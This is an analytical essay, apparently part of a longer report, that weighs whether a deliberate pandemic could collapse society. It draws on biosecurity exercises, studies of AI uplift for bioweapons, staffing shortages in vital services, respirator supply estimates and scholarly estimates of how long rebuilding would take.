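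The organisers chose these tolls. The Johns Hopkins centre says that the inputs to its models were fictional, and some of them look odd together. In Clade X, 15 million Americans die, or 4.6% of the country's population. That is more than twice the world average and about nine times the American death rate in 1918. With a fatality rate of 10%, nearly half of Americans must have caught the disease, compared with a fifth of the world. Nothing in the scenario obviously explains why one of the world's richest countries should do so badly, though an American audience was perhaps more likely to notice such figures.

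Dark Winter's designers assumed that smallpox would kill 30% of patients, and that each patient would infect many more people than some epidemiologists thought likely. The most recent comparable outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972, caused little lasting disruption. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the government imposed a quarantine and vaccinated the whole country when smallpox reappeared. The outbreak ended within about two months, with 175 cases and 35 deaths. Unlike the Americans in the exercise, however, Yugoslavia could get enough vaccine from abroad.

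The 2025 figures also show why early reports of an outbreak can mislead. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, give 54,712 cases and 821 deaths at the start, a case fatality rate of 1.5%. The rate rises to 2.7% after a month and 7% after a year, so a leader who relied on the first figures would have underestimated the eventual rate almost fivefold. Most of the rise is probably due to patients who had not yet died when they were first counted, though overwhelmed hospitals would add to it.

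### How institutions failed

In CSIS's *Dark Winter* script, institutions begin to break down while few people have died. After about a week, there are 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, and 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals have closed because they consider it too dangerous to stay open. A national scheme for sharing patients between hospitals has failed because no one wants to move contagious people around the country and the receiving hospitals are also short of staff. Only about 2,000 of 7,000 volunteer medical workers are helping in the affected states. Texas has barred people from entering from Oklahoma without proof of recent vaccination.

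The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 285 million people. They had to divide them among the families of patients, hospital workers, the worst-hit states and soldiers preparing for a possible war in the Middle East. A week later in the scenario, the vaccine had run out, most businesses in Atlanta and Philadelphia had closed, and a poll found that most Americans thought their governments had lost control.

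Dark Winter's designers wrote the hospital closures, the absent volunteers and the poll before the players arrived, so the exercise does not show that a modern society could fall apart after a few thousand infections. The players could argue about a quarantine, but they could not find out whether nurses would have come to work. In the Covid-19 pandemic, most hospitals stayed open under far greater pressure. The Ebola epidemic fits the script better, because fear kept patients and some staff away from clinics.

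The players' decisions are more informative. Despite their decades of experience in the agencies concerned, the Clade X players all agreed that one senior official with direct access to the president had to coordinate the response. Sun (2018) reports in *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* that they also faced choices about a travel ban, sending troops to an ally, and who should get a future vaccine first. The fictional president kept overruling their advice for short-term political reasons. Eric Toner, who designed the exercise, told Business Insider that even experienced officials "still have trouble dealing with something like this".

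Clade X then portrays a much wider breakdown, in which health systems collapse, the stock market crashes, riots break out, and illness incapacitates the president, members of Congress and the Supreme Court. Much of this came from the script too. Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, told Sun that the organisers "didn't want to have a Disney ending". That was reasonable for training, since a mild outbreak would not have forced anyone to make hard decisions, but the severity of the ending is therefore not a finding of the exercise.

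The 2025 Munich scenario is less dramatic. Ventilators run short and health systems reach breaking point, but the scenario does not describe governments falling. Participants complained mainly about prevention. They thought the 1972 treaty and the World Health Organization lacked the technical expertise to deal with AI-assisted weapons, and none favoured waiting to see what happened. In RAND's exercises, participants disagreed about basic matters, such as whether AI was a "game changer" or merely made existing threats worse, and what should trigger military escalation. They ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

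### The missing recovery

Dark Winter, Clade X and the 2025 exercise all ended before recovery began. Dark Winter covers less than two weeks. Clade X ends with no vaccine and a death toll that would have kept rising. The 2025 exercise continues until vaccination starts, but in the last session its participants act as an international commission of inquiry and discuss how to prevent another attack. RAND's published findings likewise concern warning, intelligence and deterrence.

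The omission is understandable, since the organisers wanted officials to fund prevention and early response, but it excludes most of what matters for collapse. Clade X players did not have to decide which factories to reopen first with 5% of the population dead, or how to pay civil servants after the tax system had stopped working. Two societies could look equally chaotic in month 20, yet one could be back to normal three years later while the other was still getting worse.

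### Annie Jacobsen's six days

Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario*, published in July 2026, follows a pandemic through to the complete breakdown of society. Jacobsen, an American journalist, interviewed dozens of officials and experts for the book. In her scenario, an engineered form of plague escapes from a Russian laboratory after an accident, spreads around the world and kills almost everyone who catches it. The publisher, Penguin Random House (2026), promises "total societal breakdown", and the New York Times reviewer Dwight Garner wrote that "Day Six is about as far as civilization gets" (quoted in The Week's *Book reviews*). By the end, the few American survivors live in what Liptak calls "feudal strongholds". A Russian antidote has saved some people but left many infertile.

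The book assumes that each patient infects about 11 others. At that rate, the disease would need nine to ten rounds of infection to spread from one person to everyone on Earth. Fitting those rounds into six days would leave only about fifteen hours for each, so most people would still be uninfected on the sixth day. If civilisation had already ended by then, the cause would have been fear and the shutdown of services rather than the number of deaths.

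Jacobsen's argument relies on fear. In *Annie Jacobsen and Geoff Bennett discuss 'Biological War' on 'Settle In'*, she said that the phrase "fear of infection" kept appearing in the Pentagon war games she had found, and that this fear always led to anarchy and insurrection. She said the games "know that or assume that", but if the planners assumed anarchy, a book based on their games cannot be independent evidence for it. Past epidemics provide some evidence that fear makes people avoid or attack each other, since frightened Liberians stopped farming together and frightened Europeans murdered their Jewish neighbours. They provide much less evidence that it leads to anarchy and insurrection, because governments survived in both places.

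Reviewers mostly admired the book as a warning, but disagreed about its assumptions. In The Spectator, a former Downing Street adviser expected specialists to question the speed and certainty of the collapse, the failure of lockdowns to contain the disease, and the design of the pathogen (*Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?*, 2026). He thought these objections missed the point, because the technology is becoming cheaper and easier to use. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British army officer who specialises in chemical and biological weapons, also defended the book. In *Apocalypse Now* (2026), he accepted that some readers may find it alarmist but supported examining "the absolute worst case". In The New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus suggested that Jacobsen might even have understated the catastrophe by keeping too close to historical precedent.

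A worst-case scenario can help find weak points, such as agencies that do not share information. It does not show how likely that scenario is, and the reviewers who praised the book's plausibility did not give a probability. The book's least convincing part is the speed of the breakdown. The claim that a disease could be much deadlier than any in the exercises is easier to defend, because the organisers mostly kept their death tolls below that of the 1918 flu pandemic.

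### Whether AI makes an attack more likely

AI could affect how many people are able to carry out an attack, and so how often attacks happen. Jacobsen told Bennett that high-ranking officials say someone in a basement with very little knowledge of biology could now make a biological weapon. The Spectator's reviewer, who shares her alarm, says a lone amateur still lacks the necessary skill and resources. The evidence from 2026 supports him for now, but is mixed on how long that will last.

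The best direct test is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 beginners attempted a set of laboratory tasks. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, which was not a significant difference. But only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed them, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group also got further on several of the individual tasks. The models tested are now well over a year old.

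Studies of written plans have had different results. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading AI model. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because someone can write a better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

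How much protection this gap provides is disputed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only by doing. It cites people who succeeded at difficult technical projects without the usual training. These cases show that some people can overcome the barrier, but they reveal little about how many others tried and failed. Some participants in the Munich exercise thought that the need for equipment, materials and practical skill would still stop most attackers, whatever AI could explain to them.

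AI developers set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. They can set one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. By late 2025 the American company Anthropic had found that one of its models could help someone with a basic technical background to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, according to the foreword to the Munich report by Severance and colleagues. The company now prevents general users from using its most capable model for protein design and some other biological research, as Axios reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Because a company has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests, its claims alone are not strong evidence that a model is dangerous or safe.

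Anthropic has also reported blocking requests for help. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes one from someone who wanted help with a research proposal that could have made a virus more harmful but could also have led to better vaccines. The person may not have meant harm or been able to do the work, and no one can count the requests that safeguards missed.

In August 2026 RAND published a report proposing nine kinds of safeguard, including limiting access to the riskiest biological data and AI tools, controlling the materials needed for a weapon, and detecting misuse early. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The report also treats public health preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to strike a country that can contain the disease.

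AI may also help defenders. In the Munich scenario it speeds up vaccine development, but distribution still begins only after a year, when 60 million people have died. One participant expected AI to help terrorists mainly to attack and states mainly to defend, because states that want biological weapons can usually hire experts already. If that is right, governments might face more attacks but contain each one better, and the overall risk of collapse could rise or fall.

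### Attribution, retaliation and further attacks

A deliberate epidemic could take longer to recover from than a natural one with the same death toll, partly because the government might not know who caused it. In the Dark Winter exercise, investigators strongly suspect a state or a group with state support but have no forensic proof. After the real anthrax letters, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, an army scientist who had already killed himself. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case.

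If the attacker is not identified, nobody can be sure that the danger is over. Officials in the Dark Winter exercise believe that the new cases come from contact with earlier victims, but they cannot rule out a second attack, and they would learn of one only when more people fell ill. Border controls and closures that a country would lift after a natural epidemic might therefore stay in place. Investors would also have reason to wait. A factory that takes eight years to repay its cost has only a 43% chance of lasting that long if there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that closes it for good.

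Suspicion could also cut off help. In the Dark Winter script, Russia makes the largest foreign offer of vaccine, 4 million doses, but American investigators think former Soviet scientists probably helped make the weapon. A president might hesitate to accept those doses, and many citizens might refuse them. Liberia in 2014 and southern Africa during the AIDS epidemic had no such reason to distrust the countries that helped them.

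Retaliation could do more damage than the disease. In a fictional poll in Dark Winter, 48% of Americans want the president to consider using nuclear weapons against any country proven to be responsible. RAND's participants could not agree on what should trigger escalation. A wrong accusation would start a war with an innocent country. War could destroy the buildings and machines that a pandemic leaves intact, so a country that suffered both could be short of people and equipment at once.

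Repeated attacks would have an effect like that of recurring plague, but on output as well as population. Suppose an attack lowers a country's output to 20% below normal, and the country closes a third of the remaining gap each year. After a single attack, output is within 5% of normal in about three and a half years. If another attack takes off a further 20 percentage points every three years, output never gets within 5% of normal while the attacks continue. The gap is 5.9% just before the second attack and 7.7% before the third, and it eventually settles at about 8.4% before each new attack.

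Later attacks would probably do less harm than this calculation assumes, because survivors may be immune, vaccines may exist and people will have learned what to do. But attackers can adapt too. In the Munich scenario, investigators find that the terrorists had drafted alternative plans, including one for a different disease. They also expected to survive on a well-stocked rural compound, so the pandemic would not necessarily have stopped them from trying again.

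## A pandemic that keeps vital workers at home

Most of the exercises ended before anyone had to explain how a pandemic could cut off a country's electricity without damaging its power stations. Researchers who have tried to explain this usually point to a shortage of workers. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) argue in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that a society will collapse if too many of the workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement die, fall ill or refuse to risk infection. They argue that this could happen even if the actual risk of infection is low, because workers act on the risk they perceive.

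### How absence could spread

People miss work in a pandemic because they are ill, in quarantine, looking after someone, or afraid. Most people can stay at home for months only as long as vital workers keep going out to supply them.

Some vital workers are hard to replace. The operators in a power station's control room sit close together, so one infection can put a whole crew into quarantine. Suppose a station has five crews and quarantine lasts two weeks. If one crew is exposed each week, two are away at any time, and the other three can cover by working longer hours. If two crews are exposed each week, four are away, and the remaining crew cannot run the station day and night. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) cites industry guidance that an energy company that had not planned for this could run out of operators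 within a few weeks. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, provided most of the paper's funding and several of its researchers.

Once the power fails, water pumps stop, and telephone networks last only as long as the fuel for their generators, which drivers have to deliver. Engineers call this a cascading failure, the spread of a breakdown from one service to others that depend on it. People without running water cannot wash properly and have to go out for supplies, so they infect one another. More vital workers then fall ill or decide to stay at home, and more services fail.

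This cycle could fade or escalate, depending on how many further absences each absence causes. If 100 absences lead to 50 more, which lead to another 25, and so on, the total levels off at 200. If every 100 lead to 80 more, the total levels off at 500. If every 100 lead to at least 100 more, absences keep growing until hardly anyone is left at work.

There is no good estimate of this number for an extreme pandemic. The nearest evidence concerns American households whose water or power was cut off during Covid-19, usually over unpaid bills. Mulhall and colleagues cite a study suggesting that a full ban on disconnections could have reduced infections by 9% and deaths by 15%. This points to a real but weak link between lost services and infection, which would be much stronger if a whole city lost its water.

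Efficient systems may be more prone to cascading failures. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether a collapse could lead to extinction, describes an experiment in which participants managed an imaginary power company supplying ten cities. Those who could move surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to lose all ten at once, presumably because sharing made small reserves look safe. The experiment varied demand rather than staffing, but a company that relies on borrowing operators from its neighbours has the same weakness if a pandemic hits them all at once. *Catastrophic Shocks through Complex Socio-Economic Systems* (Korowicz, 2013) extends the argument to supply chains, through which worker absences in one country can stop work in another, and discusses how hard it would be to restart the system.

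### Vital services during Covid-19

Food, water, power and communications all had staffing problems during Covid-19, but none failed across the United States. Mulhall and colleagues collected sector surveys and statistics that show where the strain was greatest.

Meat processing suffered most in the food industry. Its workers stand close together and shout over the machinery, which helps an airborne disease spread. At the worst point its output fell by 40%, while American farm production fell by only 2.6% in 2020. A single crowded stage of production can therefore hold up far more food than the average absence rate would suggest. Shoppers could buy other food instead of meat, but a city has no substitute for its water supply.

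About a third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations, and 40% found it hard to hire. Operators, technicians and drivers were the hardest to do without. Most data centres also struggled to keep enough operators and technicians, but they had before the pandemic too, so the disease was not the only cause. Nuclear power stations need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which takes hundreds of specialists working close together. A country like France, which gets 65% of its electricity from nuclear power, could postpone some of this work but not all of it for long.

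These shortages came from a disease that mostly killed people past working age. They show which jobs are weak points, but not how much absence a service can survive. In autumn 1918, severe absences stopped refuse collection in Oakland but not telephone calls in Philadelphia, and they passed within weeks.

### The Rensselaer repair model

Storms and ordinary breakdowns would still occur during a long pandemic, and there would be fewer people to repair the damage. In *Observations on the Effects of a Global Pandemic* (2021), Little, Roberts and Wallace of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute simulated hurricanes striking an artificial coastal county of 500,000 people. Their software estimated what each storm would damage and scheduled repair crews to restore services as fast as possible. They ran it with the full workforce, three-quarters of it and half of it.

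Staff shortages delayed the start of repairs and made restoration take about three times as long. Water and power systems needed repairs three times as often as other infrastructure. Over many runs, losing the first 25% of workers caused 501 additional outages and losing the next 25% caused 197 more, so the researchers concluded that the first quarter lost does the most damage. One possible reason is that crews are already working at full capacity after a storm, so even a few absences create a backlog of repairs.

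That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the Category 3 hurricane that the researchers describe in detail, the software scheduled no repairs with a full workforce, two with three-quarters and four with half, so each quarter lost did equal harm. For Category 2 storms, they report that losing the first quarter mattered about nine times as much as losing the second, compared with two and a half times in the overall totals. The number of repair jobs is also a poor measure of how many homes had no power. Little and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the model is best treated as evidence that losing a quarter of the workforce could slow repairs badly. In *When natural disasters and pandemics strike together, expect a slow recovery* (2021), Little said that people who plan infrastructure "just kind of assume that people are always going to be there".

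### The claim that economies fail at 40%

An expert told Rodriguez that some specialists in resilience expect an economy to collapse if 40% or more of people have died or are not working. She could not find a written source for this figure, and added that civilisation might survive even if trade and money failed at that point.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because only about half of Americans of all ages have a job in normal times. It must refer to 40% of workers, and the effect depends greatly on which workers they are. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that about 27 million Americans, roughly a sixth of everyone employed, are vital workers. The other five-sixths could stay at home for some weeks without cutting off anyone's food or water, although output would fall enormously. But a city could lose its electricity if a few hundred particular people stopped work.

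It also matters whether the missing workers are dead or at home. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay argued that supplies of food, water and power would survive even the death of half the world's people, because half the people need half as much. The commenter estimated that farming and energy make up about 15% of the world economy, and that perhaps 5% is necessary, so half the population could live on work worth about 2.5% of today's output. Survivors could farm the best land, run the better half of the power stations and work longer hours. Another commenter replied that workers would probably not turn up during a pandemic heading towards such a death toll, and that replacing them with soldiers did not look feasible.

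The main gap in the calculation, noted in the reply, is that people who stay at home still eat and drink. If half the population dies and the survivors keep working, supplies per person can hold up, but if half the workers stay at home and nobody replaces them, everyone has to share half the output. The calculation also treats workers as interchangeable, but an accountant can't learn to run a water-treatment plant safely in a week. And it works better for power stations than for pipes and cables. With half the customers, half the power stations could close, but the pipes and cables would need almost as much upkeep as before, as Egypt's canals did.

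This example shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a control room needs two operators at all times, in 12-hour shifts, and each operator can work five shifts a week. The room then needs at least six operators. Suppose also that a city depends on five such control rooms, for power, water and so on, and that its services fail if any of the rooms is short of staff. The table gives the chance that all five have enough staff, if each operator is equally likely to be absent.

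| Operators absent | Chance that all five can run, with 10 operators each | With 15 operators each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 1% | 44% |

With ten operators in each control room, the city goes from fairly safe to almost certain to fail as absence rises from 25% to 50%, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the threshold. With fifteen operators, the city would probably survive 40% absence, so no single percentage can apply to every economy. The example also assumes that absences are independent, but an infection can remove a whole crew at once, which makes small shortages more dangerous than they appear in the table.

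Experts disagree about the overall risk of collapse. Rodriguez reports that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, and several academics at Princeton think collapse would be likely if half the population died, or even if fewer people did. Most of the experts she consulted thought some regions might lose vital services for a time, but that services were extremely unlikely to fail everywhere at once. She agrees, because some places would suffer less than others and four billion survivors would find ways to keep systems running.

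### Whether workers would stay at home

Critics of the absence argument find it implausible that vital workers would stay home while society broke down. The people who run a waterworks, for example, drink its water, as do their families, and they would know what would happen if they stopped working.

This objection is strongest for small crews. An operator who is one of ten can see that her absence might shut the plant. But a worker in a large meat plant protects his family by staying home, and his absence alone hardly changes the food supply. If hundreds of his colleagues reason the same way, the plant closes, though none of them wanted that.

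Whether workers turn up will also depend on the risk. Suppose going to work carries a 1% chance of infection each week, and half of those infected die. Over twelve weeks, a worker would have about an 11% chance of infection and a 6% chance of death, and might also infect their family. Many people would refuse to work at that risk. If protective equipment cut the weekly risk tenfold, the chance of death would fall to 0.6%. That is still far higher than in almost any ordinary job, but low enough that good pay and a sense of duty might keep people working.

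Evidence from past epidemics is mixed on whether vital workers would stay at home. Fear of Ebola kept Liberian farmers out of one another's fields, and about a quarter of health centres in the affected districts of Guinea closed because staff had died or left. However, quarantines and closed roads caused some of the damage to food supplies that people often blame on fear. During Covid-19, some workers moved into their workplaces for a month to keep water-treatment plants, the electricity grid and the production of mask materials going, but they faced a much less deadly disease.

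Gopal and colleagues leave open how many workers would refuse to work, and how willingness to work depends on the fatality rate, the rate of transmission and social media. They expect stories of workers who fatally infected their own families to spread widely, even when cases are falling. Poverty, however, can keep people at work. Many American farm workers have no paid sick leave, and 41% of those who work on crops are undocumented, so some will go to work even when infected. That keeps food coming for a while but infects their colleagues.

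### How many respirators vital workers would need

If fear keeps people at home, good protective equipment could bring many of them back. Mulhall and colleagues assessed whether the United States has enough of this equipment for the first three months of an extreme pandemic, before manufacturers could greatly increase production. They assumed that disposable N95 masks would not protect most people working indoors from the disease. Those workers would need elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with filters, or powered respirators, which blow filtered air over the face.

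The researchers started from the 55 million Americans whom official orders had classed as essential during Covid-19, and assumed that 25% to 82% of them were truly vital. Their low figure, 14 million, includes all water workers and half of energy workers, but only a fifth of health workers. For that figure, they assumed that shops and restaurants would close and drivers would deliver food to people's homes. Their high figure, 45 million, includes every farm and health worker. They assumed that 70% to 100% of vital workers would each need one or two high-grade respirators.

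They estimated the supply from purchase records, hospital surveys, military budgets and market reports. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range and records the spread of results. They also reviewed published plans and interviewed eight people, mostly managers and academics from the industries concerned.

| Quantity in the United States | Central estimate | 90% range |
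|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14 to 48 million |
| Respirators they would need | 33 million | 16 to 65 million |
| National, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86 to 2.7 million |
| All rapidly accessible respirators | 7.1 million | 4.2 to 12 million |

Stockpiles would meet less than 5% of the need, and all rapidly accessible supplies would meet about a fifth. The ranges for total supply and total need do not overlap, so a shortage is likely even if several of the assumptions are wrong. But supply could be enough if only 14 million workers were vital, 70% of them needed a high-grade respirator, and each needed only one. The need would then be about 10 million respirators, which is within the range for supply.

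A weak point in the supply estimate is that about 4.8 million of the 7.1 million respirators are elastomeric ones in private workplaces such as factories. The researchers extrapolated this number from a survey of employers and assumed between one and four respirators per user. During a pandemic, someone would also have to find these respirators, obtain them from their owners and deliver them.

Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) revised the study in April 2026. Their new abstract repeats the conclusion that demand far exceeds stockpiles but gives no totals, so the table uses the 2025 figures. The main visible change is to their first recommendation, which in 2025 was to mobilise unused equipment from private firms and now also covers adapting other equipment and deciding who should get equipment first.

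Giving respirators to the most vital workers first could make a big difference. The low estimate includes only about 110,000 water workers and 660,000 energy workers. Existing stockpiles could give each of them nearly two respirators, if hospitals and the armed forces gave up theirs. Gopal and colleagues propose a similar order, starting with the people who supply food, water, power and law enforcement, and those who make more respirators. Workers who make spare parts and carry out repairs would come next, because the first group could do without them for weeks or months. Health workers would follow if supplies were short, because most people can survive longer without medical care than without water. This ranking could backfire if vital workers stopped turning up because no one would treat them when they fell ill.

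Some respirators must go to the workers who make and deliver more of them, and this part of the supply looks more secure. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that these workers would need about 270,000 respirators (range 110,000 to 660,000), while national stockpiles hold about 440,000. A government that gave its whole stockpile to hospitals in the first week might therefore lose the chance to make more.

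Mulhall and colleagues count elastomeric respirators as adequate. Gopal and colleagues doubt that these would reduce most users' risk even tenfold, because they work well only after individual fitting, which is impractical for millions of people. They prefer powered respirators, but the component estimates in Mulhall and colleagues' study imply that the United States has only about half a million of those, too few even for its water and energy workers.

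Powered respirators cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, so equipping 770,000 water and energy workers would cost about $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion, and equipping 27 million vital workers would cost $27 billion to $54 billion. Gopal and colleagues want a comfortable design for about $200 that needs no fitting and leaves the face visible. At that price, equipping all 27 million would cost $5.4 billion. They add that workers must trust the equipment before the emergency begins, because those who don't feel safe won't come to work even if the respirators are effective.

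### Clean air, housing and fallback supplies

Besides respirators, Mulhall and colleagues recommend improving the air in vital workplaces with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs near the ceiling. They think a disease more contagious than Covid-19 would require at least ten times as much clean air per person as is specified in ASHRAE 241, an American standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings. That would be difficult in a large meat plant but more realistic in a control room. Staff can build simple filter units from household fans, but researchers still need to test how much these would help against such a disease, with or without ordinary masks.

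Employers can also keep crews apart, postpone less urgent maintenance and train more people for each critical job. In the worked example, having five more operators in each control room made the city much more likely to cope with 40% absence. Training them might cost less than buying equipment, but it has to happen before the pandemic. Water utilities already have agreements to lend one another staff, which would help in a local outbreak but much less if every utility were short of staff at once.

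Housing workers on site would protect them from infection at home and on the way to work. Some crews that did this during Covid-19 had a second team quarantining at home, ready to replace them. On-site housing suits a control room with a few dozen operators better than a food industry with millions of workers. Badly run housing can spread disease, as it did among migrant farm workers who caught Covid-19 in crowded accommodation. Mulhall and colleagues therefore call for generous pay, strict standards and protection against exploitation. People with children or elderly parents may still be unable to leave home for a month.

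If these measures fail, the last defence is to meet basic needs without the usual networks. Lorries could bring water to towns whose pumps had stopped, shortwave radio could replace some telephone links, and vehicles could run on gas made from wood, as some did in the Second World War. These substitutes could keep a region alive while engineers restarted its power supply. But authorities in many places have not worked out where each town would get its water or how people would make it safe, and they would have to divide scarce fuel between lorries, farms and generators. Keeping people alive would be harder still if services had failed everywhere.

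### Whether automation reduces the number of vital workers

Gopal and colleagues expect automation to make a society more resilient, because fewer people would have to meet to produce and distribute what everyone needs. They also point out that people who work alone need no special respirator if nobody else has been in the room for the previous four to six hours. A machine that lets one technician do the work of a crowded team therefore reduces both the number of workers needed and the contact between them.

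There is little direct evidence of how much automation had reduced the number of vital workers by 2026. The estimate of 27 million is based on job counts from around the time of Covid-19 and does not adjust for automation. Advances in artificial intelligence have probably changed the number less than one might expect, because the definition of vital workers already excludes people who can work from home. Software that writes reports or plans deliveries mostly replaces those people, not the workers who repair water mains, drive tankers or cut up carcasses. Remote control of pumps and power stations would reduce the number more directly, but it needs working communications and someone nearby to deal with breakdowns.

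Automation can also leave a service with too few people in reserve. Suppose a control room has ten operators and needs six. It then automates half the work, so it needs only three operators and keeps five. At 10% absence, its chance of running short rises from about 0.2% to 0.9%. At 40% absence, the chance falls slightly, from 37% to 32%. If it had kept all ten operators after automating, the chance at 40% absence would be only about 1%.

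## How long rebuilding would take if industry were lost

If vital services stayed down for years, the survivors of a pandemic would have to rebuild industry rather than go back to work, because their factories' suppliers and many of their colleagues would be gone. Published estimates of how long rebuilding would take range from decades to thousands of years, mainly because they are based on different collapse scenarios.

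Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunter-gatherers to a modern industrial country would take about 5,000 years. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, also considers survivors who have lost both industry and farming, but assumes they still have the ruins and books of the old world. She posted this draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, considers milder collapses, in which societies temporarily lose key technologies.

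| Estimate | Starting point | Endpoint | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | Modern industrial society | About 5,000 (3,400 to 8,500) |
| Rodriguez, best case | Hunting and gathering, with ruins and books | Present technology | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | The same | The same | 1,000 to 33,000 |
| Ladish | Temporary loss of key technologies | "Complete recovery" | Decades to about 200 |

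None of these is a measurement, since no society has yet had to rebuild after the whole world lost its industry.

### Jehn's three stages

Jehn adds up three stages of development. Going from hunting and gathering to settled farming takes about 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 if the setback was only partial. Going from early farming to a society like medieval England takes another 2,500 years, and industrialising takes 500 more, for a total of about 5,000. Jehn gave each stage a probability distribution to get the range, which extends further above 5,000 than below it because the distribution for the first stage has a long upper tail.

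For the last stage, Jehn looked at the share of workers in farming. It was 50 to 80% in pre-industrial societies and began to fall around 1500, slowly for 300 years and then quickly for 200. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn assumes that nobody could do this after a global collapse.

The total applies only if survivors complete every stage in good conditions. Jehn thinks the middle stage is likely, because several societies went through it independently, but is much less sure of the other two. Modern humans existed for about 200,000 years before they built any civilisation, so the wait before the first stage could be far longer than the stage itself.

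A pandemic would be unlikely to send everyone back to hunting and gathering. Rodriguez pointed out in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*) that some two billion people practise subsistence farming. By Jehn's figures, rebuilding would take 3,000 years if survivors kept farming but lost everything that came later, and 500 years if they also kept pre-industrial towns and states.

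### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Jehn's first stage relies partly on a 2024 paper by Riris, Silva and colleagues, *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. They collected radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions, reasoning that more people leave more datable remains. For each region they fitted a curve of expected population growth and looked for periods when the evidence of human activity fell significantly below it. They found 154 of these downturns over 30,000 years. Half lasted 98 years or less, and 29 lasted more than 500.

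These figures do not show how long people take to develop farming, since many of the populations already farmed. They don't measure full recovery either. In 86% of cases the downturn ended, by the study's definition, while the population was still below its starting level. The researchers scored recovery as:

(*L* − *G*) / (*L* + *G*)

Here *L* is the fall from the starting level to the lowest point, and *G* is the gap that remains when the downturn ends. The median score was 0.64, which means a typical population had recovered about 78% of its loss.

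Jehn also puts the longest downturn at 2,000 years. The figure in the study, 2,070 years in the Near East, is how long the population took to reach its lowest point, not including its recovery. A review by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, which Jehn also cites, is a better basis for the 2,000 years. It found that farming in the Near East took about that long to develop from the first attempts.

The main finding of Riris and colleagues is that populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. Jehn infers that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has had little practice at recovering from downturns. But Riris and colleagues calculated frequency by dividing the running count of downturns in a region by the length of the current downturn, so short downturns tend to get a higher frequency value. Short downturns also give the population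 less time to fall, so part of the result could appear even if earlier downturns had no effect.

### Twenty-three regional histories

The 2,500 years for the second stage come from Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*. They used Seshat, a databank that describes past societies at 100-year intervals, and combined nine features, such as a society's scale, administration and money, into one measure of complexity. They then lined up the histories of 23 regions by the century in which each first passed a certain threshold. The combined data closely followed an S-shaped curve that rose from a low plateau to a high one over about 2,500 years.

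The length of the climb depends on where its start and end are set, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. A curve that takes 2,500 years to rise from 5% to 95% of its full height takes about 3,900 years to rise from 1% to 99%. Wand and Hoyer's alternative cut-off points, which are closer to the plateaus, give roughly 4,000 years. The first version of their paper, summarised in Wand (2022), gave only about 800 years. That version covered 18 regions and used only the part of each region's history without an abrupt change of state.

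The 23 regions also include only those that passed the threshold. Wand and Hoyer had to drop 12 others that never did, including every region in Oceania and Australia. Many of the 12 had only a few centuries of data, so they might have followed the same path later, but the study cannot show that they would have.

*Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024), a news article about the study, describes the 2,500 years as the time needed by societies that develop in isolation. The study does not support that description, because in most regions the rise in complexity included conquest by other societies or influence from them. Every region also had crises in which complexity fell sharply and later recovered, so the 2,500 years already include some collapses and rebuilding.

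### Why a second time would differ

The people in these histories developed farming, states and industry without a model to copy, and they spent much of the time on discoveries that survivors of a pandemic would not have to make again. Early farmers, for example, took centuries to turn wild grasses into the productive crops that survivors would inherit. But early farmers had untouched deposits of ore and coal, and they already had the skills their way of life required, which most people in modern cities lack.

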